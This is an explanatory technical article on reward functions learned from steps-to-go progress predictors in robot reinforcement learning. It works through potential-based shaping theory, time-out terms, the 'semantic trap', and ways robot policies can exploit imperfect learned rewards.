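# Reward functions learned from progress predictors in robotics: how well they work and where they fail

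## How predicted time to the goal becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program chooses actions, a number called the reward scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to score higher on later attempts. Video games come with a score that can serve as the reward, but for a task such as pushing a peg into a socket with a robot arm, someone has to supply one. An increasingly common approach is to train a neural network, called a progress predictor, to estimate from camera images how far the task has advanced, and to reward the robot whenever that estimate increases.

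*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid et al., NeurIPS 2025) trains a network to predict steps-to-go, the number of time steps left until the robot reaches its goal. The robot is rewarded when this number falls, and a number close to zero counts as success.

### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A policy is the program that controls the robot. At each time step it receives an observation, usually one or more camera images and sometimes the joint angles, and outputs an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. Most current policies are neural networks that output probabilities over actions, so papers write them as $\pi(a \mid o)$. One attempt at a task is called an episode or a rollout, and the full record of its observations and actions is called a trajectory.

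Each action earns a reward $r_t$, but training doesn't aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now until the episode ends, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight and a reward twenty steps away about 12%, so the robot effectively optimises over a couple of dozen steps. Discounting is optional, and *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) omits it. A value function predicts the return from a given observation, assuming the robot follows a particular policy from there.

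A demonstration is a recording of somebody doing the task properly, typically by steering the robot by remote control. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy demonstrations by outputting the action the demonstrator took at each recorded observation. It needs no reward, which *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robotics library, counts among the method's main practical advantages. But small copying errors compound over an episode, and the policy can at best match the demonstrator. It's therefore natural to clone first and then improve the policy by reinforcement learning, which does need a reward.

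### Why rewards for physical robots are hard to write

The easiest reward to define is given once, when the task succeeds. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward does not distinguish an action that advances the task from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work. If the policy rarely succeeds at first, it has hardly anything to learn from.

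One remedy is a denser reward, such as the distance between the peg and the socket, but someone has to choose the right quantity for each new task and the robot has to measure it. A simulator provides the peg's position directly, while a real robot has to estimate it from images. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the usual process as repeatedly training a policy, finding unintended behavior and revising the reward, with separate engineering work for the measurements. This may be practical for one task, but not for thousands.

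The patching is necessary because an optimiser finds any behaviour that the formula rewards, whether or not it was intended. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as a general hazard of optimisation-based control, and a learned reward does not remove it. Reward hacking means that a policy earns more predicted reward without doing the intended task. Over-optimisation means training past the point where true success stalls or falls, while the learned reward still rises. Reward misgeneralisation is a fault in the reward model itself, which scores new situations using a cue that matched success only in its training data.

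In an example from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a model that scores robot videos for progress and success, gave a rollout in which the robot opened the upper drawer as high a score as one in which it opened the middle drawer. *CriticHack* calls this a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performs the instructed action on a different object from the one named.

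### Stage one: learning to count the remaining steps

The recipe of Ghasemipour and colleagues has two stages. The first starts from PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that takes images and text as input and produces text. The team trained it further on robot demonstrations with two objectives at once. One was ordinary behaviour cloning. The other was steps-to-go prediction, with this loss:

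$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{steps-to-go}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(t' - t \mid o_t, g_{t'})\big]$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time t, $g_{t'}$ is a goal that the same trajectory reaches at a later time t′, and the expectation is over the demonstration data. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the true gap t′ − t. In a demonstration of "move the blue cube to the green star" that finishes at step 40, the frame at step 30 has the label 10. The only annotations needed are the instruction and the moment at which the goal was reached, which in many datasets is the last frame.

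PaLI produces text tokens, so the network predicts the step count by choosing a token. In LanguageTable, an environment where a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a board, it chooses among 50 tokens, each covering about two steps in the range from 0 to 100. For Aloha, a two-armed robot, there is one token for every number from 0 to 300. The same network also outputs the robot's actions, and the text input determines whether it returns an action or a count.

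What comes out is a probability distribution over the remaining steps. The recipe reduces it to its mean:

$$d(o, g) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\text{steps-to-go} \mid o, g)}[\text{steps-to-go}]$$

The mean moves smoothly even though the bins are coarse, because probability can shift gradually from one bin to the next. It also discards information about the spread of the distribution, so a mean of 9 could come from near certainty about nine steps or from probability split between two steps and a much larger number. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose the mean because it is simple and fits the idea of a value function. They mention risk-sensitive alternatives but leave them to later work.

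Two formulas turn d into training signals. The reward for an action is the drop in predicted steps-to-go over one time step,

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g),$$

and the success detector declares the task done when $d(o, g) \le s$, with s a small threshold. The paper gives no number for s beyond "a very small number of timesteps".

The reward is measured in steps, which makes it easy to interpret. If the predictions are accurate, a policy that works at the demonstrators' average pace earns about +1 per step. A policy twice as fast earns +2, standing still earns 0, and a setback that adds five steps to the predicted time earns −5.

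### Stage two: practice against a frozen checkpoint

In the second stage, the robot practises. The team freezes the weights of one checkpoint, a saved copy of the stage-one network, and uses it as the reward model that computes every d from then on. A second stage-one checkpoint becomes the policy and keeps learning.

The policy and steps-to-go checkpoints can come from different points in training. For Aloha, the policy reached its lowest held-out error after roughly 5,000 to 10,000 training steps, but its success rate on the task was still poor. Training it for 100,000 to 300,000 steps, long after held-out error indicated overfitting, improved it substantially. The steps-to-go checkpoint came from the point of lowest held-out error, as usual.

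One iteration of practice then runs as follows.

1. The system samples an instruction, and the policy acts on it. The episode ends when $d \le s$, when it reaches a maximum length, or when a human operator stops it.
2. The frozen checkpoint labels every observation in the episode with its d. Subtracting neighbouring labels gives the rewards, and summing those with γ = 0.9 gives a return $R_t$ for each action.
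3. The observation, action, goal and return go into a buffer. Once the buffer holds enough for 16 updates with batches of 64, data collection pauses.
4. The system makes 16 updates to the policy, empties the buffer and starts again with the new policy.

The updates use REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a loss of $-c \cdot R_t \cdot \log p(a_t \mid o_t, g)$ for each recorded action. A positive return $R_t$ makes the action more likely in similar situations, a negative return makes it less likely, and returns further from zero produce larger updates. The constant c = 0.05 keeps the updates moderate. Its value comes from a rough calculation that a policy gaining two steps at every time step would have a return of about 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, which c scales to 1.

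In step 1, the robot doesn't wait for the network to check each image. A background process checks the newest observation whenever the network is free, so some observations aren't checked for success during the episode.

The loop needs no task-specific reward code and no human success labels. One person can supervise several robots, mostly by putting objects back when they fall off the table. In the team's experiments, the loop raised success rates in simulation and on real robots. The whole loop depends on d, however, and the project page of *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) lists a miscalibrated d as a limitation and gives thresholds and filtering as countermeasures.

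### A dropped peg, in numbers

In this example, a robot drops a peg while carrying it towards a socket. The numbers below are invented, with s = 1 and γ = 0.9. Each row's reward is for the action taken at that step, so it is calculated by comparing d in that row with d in the next.

| Step | What the camera shows | d | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gripper carries the peg towards the socket | 6 | +2 | 3.14 |
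| 1 | The peg is nearly lined up | 4 | +2 | 1.27 |
| 2 | The peg is at the opening; the gripper lets go too early | 2 | −7 | −0.81 |
| 3 | The peg lies on the table | 9 | +2 | 6.88 |
| 4 | The gripper closes on the peg again | 7 | +2 | 5.42 |
| 5 | The peg is back near the socket | 5 | +2 | 3.80 |
| 6 | The peg is entering the socket | 3 | +2 | 2.00 |
| 7 | The peg is in; d ≤ 1 ends the episode | 1 | | |

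The jump at step 3 could come from a distribution with two peaks. If the network gives a 30% chance to a quick save in 2 steps and a 70% chance to a full recovery in 12, the mean is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9. Letting go therefore loses seven points, its return is negative, and the update makes it less likely. The update also makes the action at step 1 less likely, even though it was a good action, because it came just before a bad one and REINFORCE can't separate the two from this rollout alone.

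The undiscounted rewards in the table add up to 5, the first d minus the last, because the values in between cancel. A run from 6 to 1 without the drop would also total 5. The drop lowers the first action's return only because of discounting. That return is 3.14 here, compared with 4.61 in a clean run of 6, 4, 2, 1. The first action after the drop has the highest return in the table because there is so much lost progress to make up.

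Real predictions can look much like the invented ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues plot d over an Aloha rollout in which one arm holds a socket and the other inserts a peg. When the robot dropped the peg, d rose. When it picked the peg up at an angle that made insertion impossible, d stayed high. When it dropped the peg a second time, d fell, because a proper grasp was possible again. A rule that penalized every drop would have been wrong about the second one. In another clip, the socket began to slip from the left gripper, barely visible in one of the four camera views, and the prediction immediately spread over a range of recovery times.

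The team selected these moments to illustrate the method, so they show what the network can detect but not how often it does. The training data also help explain them. The Aloha demonstrations were all successful, but their generous time limit left room for mistakes and recoveries, so the network was probably trained on many episodes in which a peg was dropped and the task still succeeded.

### Other ways to label progress

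Steps-to-go is one of several labels that a recording provides with almost no extra work. In the earlier 40-step demonstration, the frame at step 20 has 20 steps to go, and the frame at step 30 has 10.

The most common alternative is normalised time, t/T, which gives the two frames 0.5 and 0.75. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, so the first frame of an expert video has the value 0 and the last has the value 1. Normalised time does not reflect speed. If a slower demonstrator takes 80 steps and spends them in the same proportions, the same stage of the task still scores 0.75, while steps-to-go doubles from 10 to 20. A reward in steps favours faster execution, but its labels also depend on how quickly the demonstrators moved. The paper also introduced a standard test of progress predictors, value-order correlation (VOC),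 which measures how closely the predicted values follow the time order of the frames in a successful video. VOC runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A ranking model learns only the order of frames, for example that frame 30 comes after frame 20. Rank2Reward, a 2024 method, trains such a model to score each frame, and the difference between two frames' scores determines the predicted probability that one comes later. The scores have no unit, so a gap of 0.2 at one point in the task need not represent the same amount of progress as a gap of 0.2 at another.

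Other models predict the change between two frames directly. *TimeRewarder* (2025) estimates a signed distance in time, which in this example is ten steps forward. Robo-Dopamine, another recent reward model, divides a forward change by the distance that remained, so covering ten of the last twenty steps is a "hop" of +0.5. A signed change can serve as a reward without any subtraction. But Zhang and colleagues observe that to recover total progress, these models must chain many local judgements, whose errors can accumulate. The steps-to-go recipe instead predicts d for each frame separately and subtracts, so the total over any stretch depends only on the predictions at its two ends.

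Value functions are the closest existing idea to time-to-goal predictors. If a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, with no discounting, the expected return under the demonstrators' policy is exactly −d. RECAP, a method from Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence, builds on this. Its value function predicts the negative number of steps to success, divided by the maximum episode length for the task, as a distribution over 201 bins. With a maximum of 100 steps, frame 30, which is 10 steps from success, gets −0.10.

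RECAP differs from the steps-to-go recipe in two important ways. First, its training data includes failed episodes, which carry a large penalty, so hopeless situations get a distinct label. Second, it uses the value function to sort recorded actions into better and worse, rather than rewarding the robot for changes in the value. It adds each action's rating to the policy's text input during training, then runs the policy with that input set to "better".

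Many reward models don't measure time. Some output a probability of success, and RoboReward grades a finished rollout from 1 to 5. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what each one's output estimates: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two executions is better, how much time or return remains, or some mixture of these. It puts the steps-to-go recipe in the fourth group, under temporal distance, alongside RynnValue, which predicts seconds to completion instead of control steps. This sorting is useful because two models can both output a number between 0 and 1 even though the numbers measure quite different things.

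### Where the idea came from

The first robot rewards to use time used it to learn what images have in common. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) trained a network to map images to points so that two views of the same moment were close together and different moments of the same video were far apart. A robot then earned reward at each time step for keeping its camera image close to the matching frame of a human demonstration. They used this reward and a single human video to teach a real robot to pour. The reward measured how well the robot kept up with one recording, and no part of the system predicted time.

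In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019), Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues trained a network to predict time to the goal. The network took two states that the robot had visited in the same episode, at steps i and j, and learned by regression to output the gap j − i. Unlike the later recipe, it used data from the robot's own attempts rather than from demonstrations. They kept refitting the network as the policy changed. The reward at every step was the negative predicted distance to the goal, not the change in that distance.

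The method sums the distance over the whole episode because the learned distance only counts cases in which the robot reached the goal. Hartikainen and colleagues give the example of a short path that takes two steps but sometimes leads to a dead end, and a safe path that takes three. The learned distance along the short path is 2 however often the dead end occurs, so a policy that simply minimised it would always take the short path. Summing the distance penalises the dead end, since a robot stuck far from the goal adds a large distance at every remaining step. On hardware, a robotic hand trained with this method learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees in eight hours, with ten human preference judgements to specify the goal.

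The difference form of the reward goes back at least to Lee and colleagues in 2021. According to *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), their network learned to predict proximity to the goal, which decayed exponentially with distance along expert trajectories, and the robot's reward was the change in proximity. The network was also trained on the robot's own attempts, with a target of zero. This guarded against undeserved high scores but also discouraged exploration, because even useful shortcuts got low scores if no expert had taken them.

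Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, applied the difference reward to large-scale video. Their method, VIP, learned from first-person videos of daily activities to represent images so that their distance to a goal image reflected the discounted number of steps needed to reach it. The robot's reward was the reduction in that distance. The VIP paper already splits this reward into a state score plus a shaping term, using the same algebra as the steps-to-go paper. It also gives an early warning about reward hacking. When the team gave a trajectory optimiser a larger budget, VIP's results improved but those of rival image representations got worse, and the team attributed this decline to reward hacking.

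Few parts of the steps-to-go recipe of Ghasemipour and colleagues were new. Their contribution was to put them inside a large pretrained model that also controls the robot, and to use the predicted steps to go to detect success as well. They regard GVL, a 2024 method from Ma and colleagues, as an extension of their work. GVL does no robot training. It gives an off-the-shelf vision-language model 30 frames from a video in shuffled order, with the first frame as an anchor, and asks for a completion percentage for each. The shuffling was essential because, with the frames in their original order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages whatever the robot was doing.

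## What reward-shaping theory says about the steps-to-go reward

If the network makes no mistakes, d(o, g) is exactly the average number of steps the demonstrators would still need, and any remaining fault lies in the reward formula. Two teams have analysed this kind of formula with nearly identical algebra and reached opposite conclusions. Ghasemipour and colleagues call the reward well shaped and argue that it produces policies that are faster than the demonstrators. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, argue that rewarding a robot for the change in its progress encourages it to stop short of the goal. Both arguments draw on a theorem about adding rewards to a task.

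### The shaping theorem

Extra rewards meant as guidance can change which behaviour is best. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It ended up riding around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of every lap earned a reward.

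Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward. Their safe form uses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. A move from state s to state s′ earns, on top of the task reward R,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

with the same γ that discounts the return. Every policy that is optimal for R + F is then optimal for R alone, and vice versa. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition: each step takes back the potential that the previous step paid out.

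The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

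This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to any policy's value, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

The theorem assumes that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, and that Φ depends only on the state. A camera image can serve as the state only if it shows everything relevant. Without discounting (γ = 1), every policy must also eventually reach a final state, where Φ must be 0.

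The theorem allows any potential, but some speed up learning more than others. If Φ were the best policy's value function, the best achievable shaped return would be 0 from every state, and learning would be easy. A good approximation of that value function is therefore a sensible potential, and the demonstrators' value function is an obvious candidate.

### Where an episode stops

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when an episode stops after N steps. In the sum of the discounted shaping rewards, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

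$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on the robot's actions, so it can't change which policy is best. The term γ^NΦ(s_N) can, because the robot's actions affect which state it ends in.

In Grześ's counterexample, an episode can end in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. The shaped reward therefore favours the second state for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

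The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time-out. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the final move, but this only shifts the problem back a step, because the second-to-last state's potential is then left over.

Current robot-learning systems differ in how they handle the end of an episode. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a shaping reward from predicted progress to a task reward and removes the next state's potential at both successes and time-outs, as Grześ requires. *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for long manipulation tasks, sets the whole shaping reward to zero on final moves, which is the fix Grześ found insufficient. It also anneals its shaping coefficient linearly, so the size of the leftover term changes during training.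 *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned potential isn't automatically zero at the end of an episode, so the programmer has to set it to zero there.

The correction looks odd when the potential runs from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. If predicted progress is 0.95 just before success and the task reward is 1, the successful step earns only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, because the robot received the other 0.95 on earlier steps. With −d as the potential, success needs no correction because −d is already 0 there, but a time-out still needs one.

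The repair also has a drawback. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), if the task reward is given only at the goal, all finite episodes that miss the goal have the same total return. An attempt that stops a centimetre short scores the same as one that never moved. The paper's method therefore keeps nonzero potentials at the end of an episode, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

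### Splitting the steps-to-go reward

The steps-to-go recipe has no separate task reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Ghasemipour and colleagues get around this by splitting the reward in two. They use the fact that V(o) = −d(o), with the goal g left out for brevity, is the demonstrators' undiscounted value function when every step before the goal costs 1. The progress-difference reward is therefore V(next) − V(now), and adding and subtracting γV(next) gives

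$$r_t = \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,V(o_{t+1})}_{\text{core reward}} + \underbrace{\gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

The second part is potential-based shaping with V as the potential. Except for effects at the end of the episode, it doesn't change which policy is best, so the core reward determines what the robot should do. At γ = 0.9, the core reward for each step is −d/10, where d is the number of steps the demonstrators would still need from the state the robot reaches. The reward is therefore −5 if they would need 50 more steps and −0.5 if they would need 5.

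Apart from scale, this is the older reward of Hartikainen and colleagues, who penalized the robot at every step by its predicted distance to the goal. With the same d and γ, the two rewards rank successful policies identically.

Summing over an episode whose last action is at step T, Ghasemipour and colleagues simplify the return to

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,V(o_{i+1}) \;-\; V(o_t).$$

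They see two benefits in this formula, the first of which is lower variance. Subtracting a baseline, meaning a number that depends only on the current observation, from the return leaves REINFORCE's average update unchanged but can make individual updates less noisy. Here the term −V(o_t) = d(o_t) provides the baseline, so a separate one doesn't have to be learned.

If the robot moves at the demonstrators' pace with γ = 0.9, the sum of core rewards is about −190 when it starts 200 steps from the goal, but only about −3.5 when it starts ten steps away. Most of that gap comes from the robot's position rather than the quality of its action. With the baseline, the returns are about 10 and 6.5. These are comparable in size but not centred on zero, so actions at the demonstrators' ordinary pace still get reinforced.

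The other benefit is that the core reward pulls the policy towards states the demonstrators handle well. It is highest where V is high, which is where the demonstrators would finish soon. Ghasemipour and colleagues regard this as implicit regularisation, since the policy can become faster than the demonstrators while staying in states familiar to them.

But the pull can also make the robot pass up the fastest route. Suppose a robot starts at d = 10 and can choose between two routes. On the familiar route, one move brings it to d = 5, and it then finishes at the demonstrators' pace, taking six steps in all. On the other, d falls to 9 and then 8, and a shortcut the demonstrators never use finishes the task on the third step. At γ = 0.9, the familiar route earns 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.59 = 8.7, while the shortcut earns 1 + 0.9 + 6.5 = 8.4. Although d is correct throughout and both routes beat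 the demonstrators' ten steps, the slower one earns more because its progress comes earlier.

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses a closely related trade-off, in which an algorithm shortens its planning horizon and uses a guessed value function for everything beyond it. Its main theorem splits the resulting performance loss into a learning error and a bias. A shorter horizon makes the learning error easier to reduce, but the bias can be large if the guess is bad. In the steps-to-go reward, V exactly captures how well the demonstrators would do, so it is too pessimistic wherever a robot could do much better.

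### The term missing at a time-out

The simplified return omits the term that Grześ identified. The full expression is

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,V(o_{i+1}) - V(o_t) + \gamma^{\,T-t+1}\,V(o_{T+1}),$$

where $o_{T+1}$ is the last observation of the episode. At success V is 0 and the extra term vanishes. (If the success detector stops the episode at a small positive d, a small remainder survives.) At a time-out, or when an operator stops a failed attempt, V is negative and the term can be large.

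Suppose the last action before a time-out moves the robot from d = 10 to d = 9. Its reward is 1, and so is its return, since nothing follows. The simplified formula gives 10 − 0.1 × 9 = 9.1 because it omits the term −0.9 × 9 = −8.1. Adding that term gives the correct return of 1. The omission affects only the interpretation, not the training loop, which adds up the actual rewards.

In the full formula, an action's return is the present d minus a weighted average of all later values of d. At γ = 0.9, the next observation has a weight of 0.1, the one after that 0.09, then 0.081, and the last observation gets all the remaining weight. The return would be the same if the robot stayed in its last position forever. A time-out therefore counts as being stuck there permanently under the actual reward, but as reaching the goal under the simplified formula.

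This also changes what happens as γ approaches 1. Ghasemipour and colleagues write that the return then favours trajectories whose states have high value under the demonstrators' policy, which is true if episodes are long compared with 1/(1 − γ) steps. In an episode of fixed length, nearly all the weight moves to the last observation, and the return becomes the first d minus the last. At their setting of γ = 0.9, the last observation has a weight of 0.59 for an action five steps before the end but 0.005 for one fifty steps before, so the missing term matters mainly for the last couple of dozen actions of a failed episode.

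### The semantic trap

Tan and colleagues start from progress Φ between 0 and 1 and the reward Φ(next) − Φ(now). For an episode that never ends, they show that the return is

$$(1-\gamma)\big[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_3) + \dots\big] - \Phi(s_0).$$

This is the same decomposition, with Φ in place of V. Ghasemipour and colleagues see a useful pull towards familiar states, but Tan and colleagues see a "perverse incentive" to reach a high-progress state and stay there, accumulating reward, rather than take the risk of finishing. They call this the semantic trap.

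The worked comparison uses γ = 0.9 and a start at d = 10. One robot jumps to d = 1 in a single step and stays there. It earns 9 at once and nothing afterwards, for a return of 9. Another finishes the task in ten even steps, and its return is

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^9 = \frac{1-0.9^{10}}{1-0.9} \approx 6.5.$$

The plain difference therefore ranks the robot that never finishes above the one that does, whereas a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise would reverse that order.

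Tan and colleagues propose the reward γΦ(next) − Φ(now) plus a separate reward for success. With Φ = −d, the jump earns 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1. Each later step at d = 1 earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which adds a discounted total of 0.9 if the robot stays there forever. The robot that stops short therefore gets 9.1 + 0.9 = 10. The robot that finishes also gets 10 from shaping, because the intermediate terms cancel and d ends at 0. The shaping totals are now equal, so the success reward determines which robot gets more. If that reward is 1, the robot that finishes on the tenth step gets 10.39 in total.

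The plain difference can therefore reverse the ranking of two policies, but it doesn't reward standing still, since a stationary robot gets exactly 0 per step. The rewards that seem to accumulate in the rewritten return are the original one-time reward for progress, spread over all later steps. Tan and colleagues also drop a final term, $\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)$, from their derivation by letting the episode run forever. When an episode ends in success, that term adds the reward the robot would get in the rewritten return for staying at full progress from then on. With the term restored, finishing gives a higher return than moving at the same pace and stopping just before the end.

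If d is perfect, a robot as capable as the demonstrators has no reason to stop before the goal. By definition, the demonstrators' behaviour lowers d by an average of one step per time step, so copying them earns an average of +1 per step until the goal, which is always more than the zero earned by stopping. In the worked example, the robot that jumped to d = 1 would earn a higher return, 9.9, by finishing on the next step.

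Under the plain difference, a robot less skilled than the demonstrators can get a higher return by waiting than by trying to finish. Suppose it is at d = 1 and its final move succeeds half the time. A failure sends it back to d = 10, nine steps from where it can try again. At γ = 0.9, success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives −9, and the nine steps back recover only 5.5 after discounting. Repeated attempts have an expected return of about −1.5, while waiting returns 0. With the γ-corrected reward and a separate reward for success, trying is better, because waiting never earns the success reward.

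The size of γ matters as much as the missing factor in the formula. In both examples, the plain difference favours finishing once γ exceeds about 0.976. This threshold depends on the length of the task relative to the horizon 1/(1 − γ), so a task lasting hundreds of steps needs a higher γ. Ghasemipour and colleagues used γ = 0.9 in their experiments, which gives a horizon of only ten steps. In that setting, the objection of Tan and colleagues matters for a policy that struggles with the last precise movement, but matters very little for one that can already finish.

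### Loops and lingering

The table extends the comparison to four reward designs and two more behaviours. In the first added behaviour, the robot approaches in equal steps but stops at d = 1. In the second, it alternates between d = 10 and d = 8. The level of progress is 10 − d. All returns use γ = 0.9 and unlimited time, and none includes a separate reward for success.

| Reward for each step | Finishes in ten even steps | Even steps, stops at d = 1 | Jumps to d = 1, stays | Loops between 10 and 8 |
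|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of progress | 30.3 | 61.3 | 90.0 | 10.5 |
| Positive changes only | 6.5 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Plain difference | 6.5 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| γ-corrected difference | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Rewarding the level of progress at every step is the worst choice for a task that should end. The rewards stop when the robot succeeds, so by finishing it gives up everything it could have collected by waiting near the goal. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, instead rewards changes in progress and adds one-off bonuses for completion. It does this because an installed bulb stays in its socket, and rewarding that at every step would encourage the robot to let time run out.

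Fixing something else can easily reintroduce the problem. Differences in potential become small near the goal, which can make the final movements sluggish. To prevent this, *Reward-Zero* (2026) adds a bonus that switches on smoothly as progress approaches a threshold, multiplied by one plus the change in potential. When the robot stands still, the change is zero and the multiplier is one, so the robot still receives the bonus. The sign of the level also matters. Hartikainen and colleagues penalized the robot for its remaining distance, so every extra step before the goal lowers its total reward, and reaching the goal ends the penalty.

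Rewarding only positive changes prevents the robot from collecting reward by standing still, but lets it collect reward by moving in loops. In the table, the robot that goes back and forth between 10 and 8 gets the most reward because its retreats aren't penalized. This is the same failure as the bicycle's circling. Someone might cause it unintentionally by discarding negative rewards for another reason, such as noisy predictions.

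Under the plain difference, a retreat subtracts the same reward that the advance added. With discounting, the looping robot still has a net return of 1.1, because each advance comes one step before the retreat that cancels it, but it would get 2 by advancing to d = 8 and staying there.

An experiment with a simulated humanoid seems to contradict this. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to climb onto high platforms and compared several rewards. One reward was for moving in the direction of the goal, and another they describe as the difference between the previous and current distance to it. With both, the robot moved back and forth at the platform's edge, retreating abruptly and then advancing slowly. Wang and colleagues explain that such rewards let the robot accumulate forward progress without committing to the climb. This explanation fits the direction reward, since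 a quick retreat takes fewer steps than a slow advance, but not an exact signed difference, under which the whole cycle earns nothing before discounting. The total reward also included a constant survival bonus, meant to discourage early termination, and penalties for hard contacts, so training may have gotten stuck on this behavior because staying at the edge was safe.

Wang and colleagues' own solution, the ratchet reward, gives 0 when the robot beats its best progress so far in the episode and −1 otherwise, so the robot is still penalized while it regains lost progress. The reward also ignores the size of each improvement, so it doesn't encourage rushing. A distance penalty did encourage rushing. When the team weakened the safety penalties enough for that reward to succeed, the robot threw itself onto the platform with violent full-body jumps. Because the ratchet reward depends on the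 episode's history, the team had to give the best progress so far to the network that estimates values during training.

The γ-corrected difference gives all four behaviours in the table the same return, as the theorem implies, so this reward isn't enough on its own. With unlimited time, or a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, every policy has the same expected return from the same start. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses γΦ(now) − Φ(before) as the reward in its training loop and cites the theorem for policy invariance. But if nothing else rewards success, the theorem only preserves the optimal policies for a reward of zero, and every policy is optimal for that reward. Any preference for finishing then has to come from elsewhere, such as the potential left over at the end of the episode.

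The correction also requires knowing the level of progress, because γΦ(next) − Φ(now) equals the plain change minus (1 − γ)Φ(next). The change-only models that Zhang and colleagues list provide the change but not the level. *Robo-Dopamine*, one of these models, reconstructs the level by averaging three estimates: one accumulated step by step, one measured from the start and one measured back from the goal.

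At γ = 1 the plain and corrected differences are the same, and their sum over an episode is the first d minus the last. Loops, pauses and detours therefore add nothing, and a slow success earns the same reward as a fast one. If d is correct, no episode can earn more than one that reaches the goal. If d is wrong, a policy can gain undeserved reward only by ending the episode in a state that the model wrongly rates as close to the goal, perhaps because the gripper hides the peg from the camera. With discounting, a policy can also gain by passing through such a state early, because the negative reward that later offsets the gain is discounted.

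### What the repair protects

With the γ correction and a zero potential wherever an episode stops, the shaped reward and the success reward have the same best policies. This doesn't ensure that the success reward is correct. In the simulated experiments of Nie and colleagues, the simulator determines whether the robot has succeeded, so a fault in their progress model may slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

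*Robo-Dopamine* is designed to train real robots without constant human monitoring, so it also uses the predictor to judge success, counting a task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95. The invariance proof therefore applies to predicted success rather than actual success. If holding a peg in front of the socket produces an estimate of 0.96, a policy that does this as quickly as possible can be optimal under the success reward, and it remains optimal after the correction. The shaping may also help the robot find this behaviour sooner, because the inflated estimate raises the potential as the robot approaches that position.

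## What a steps-to-go model actually estimates

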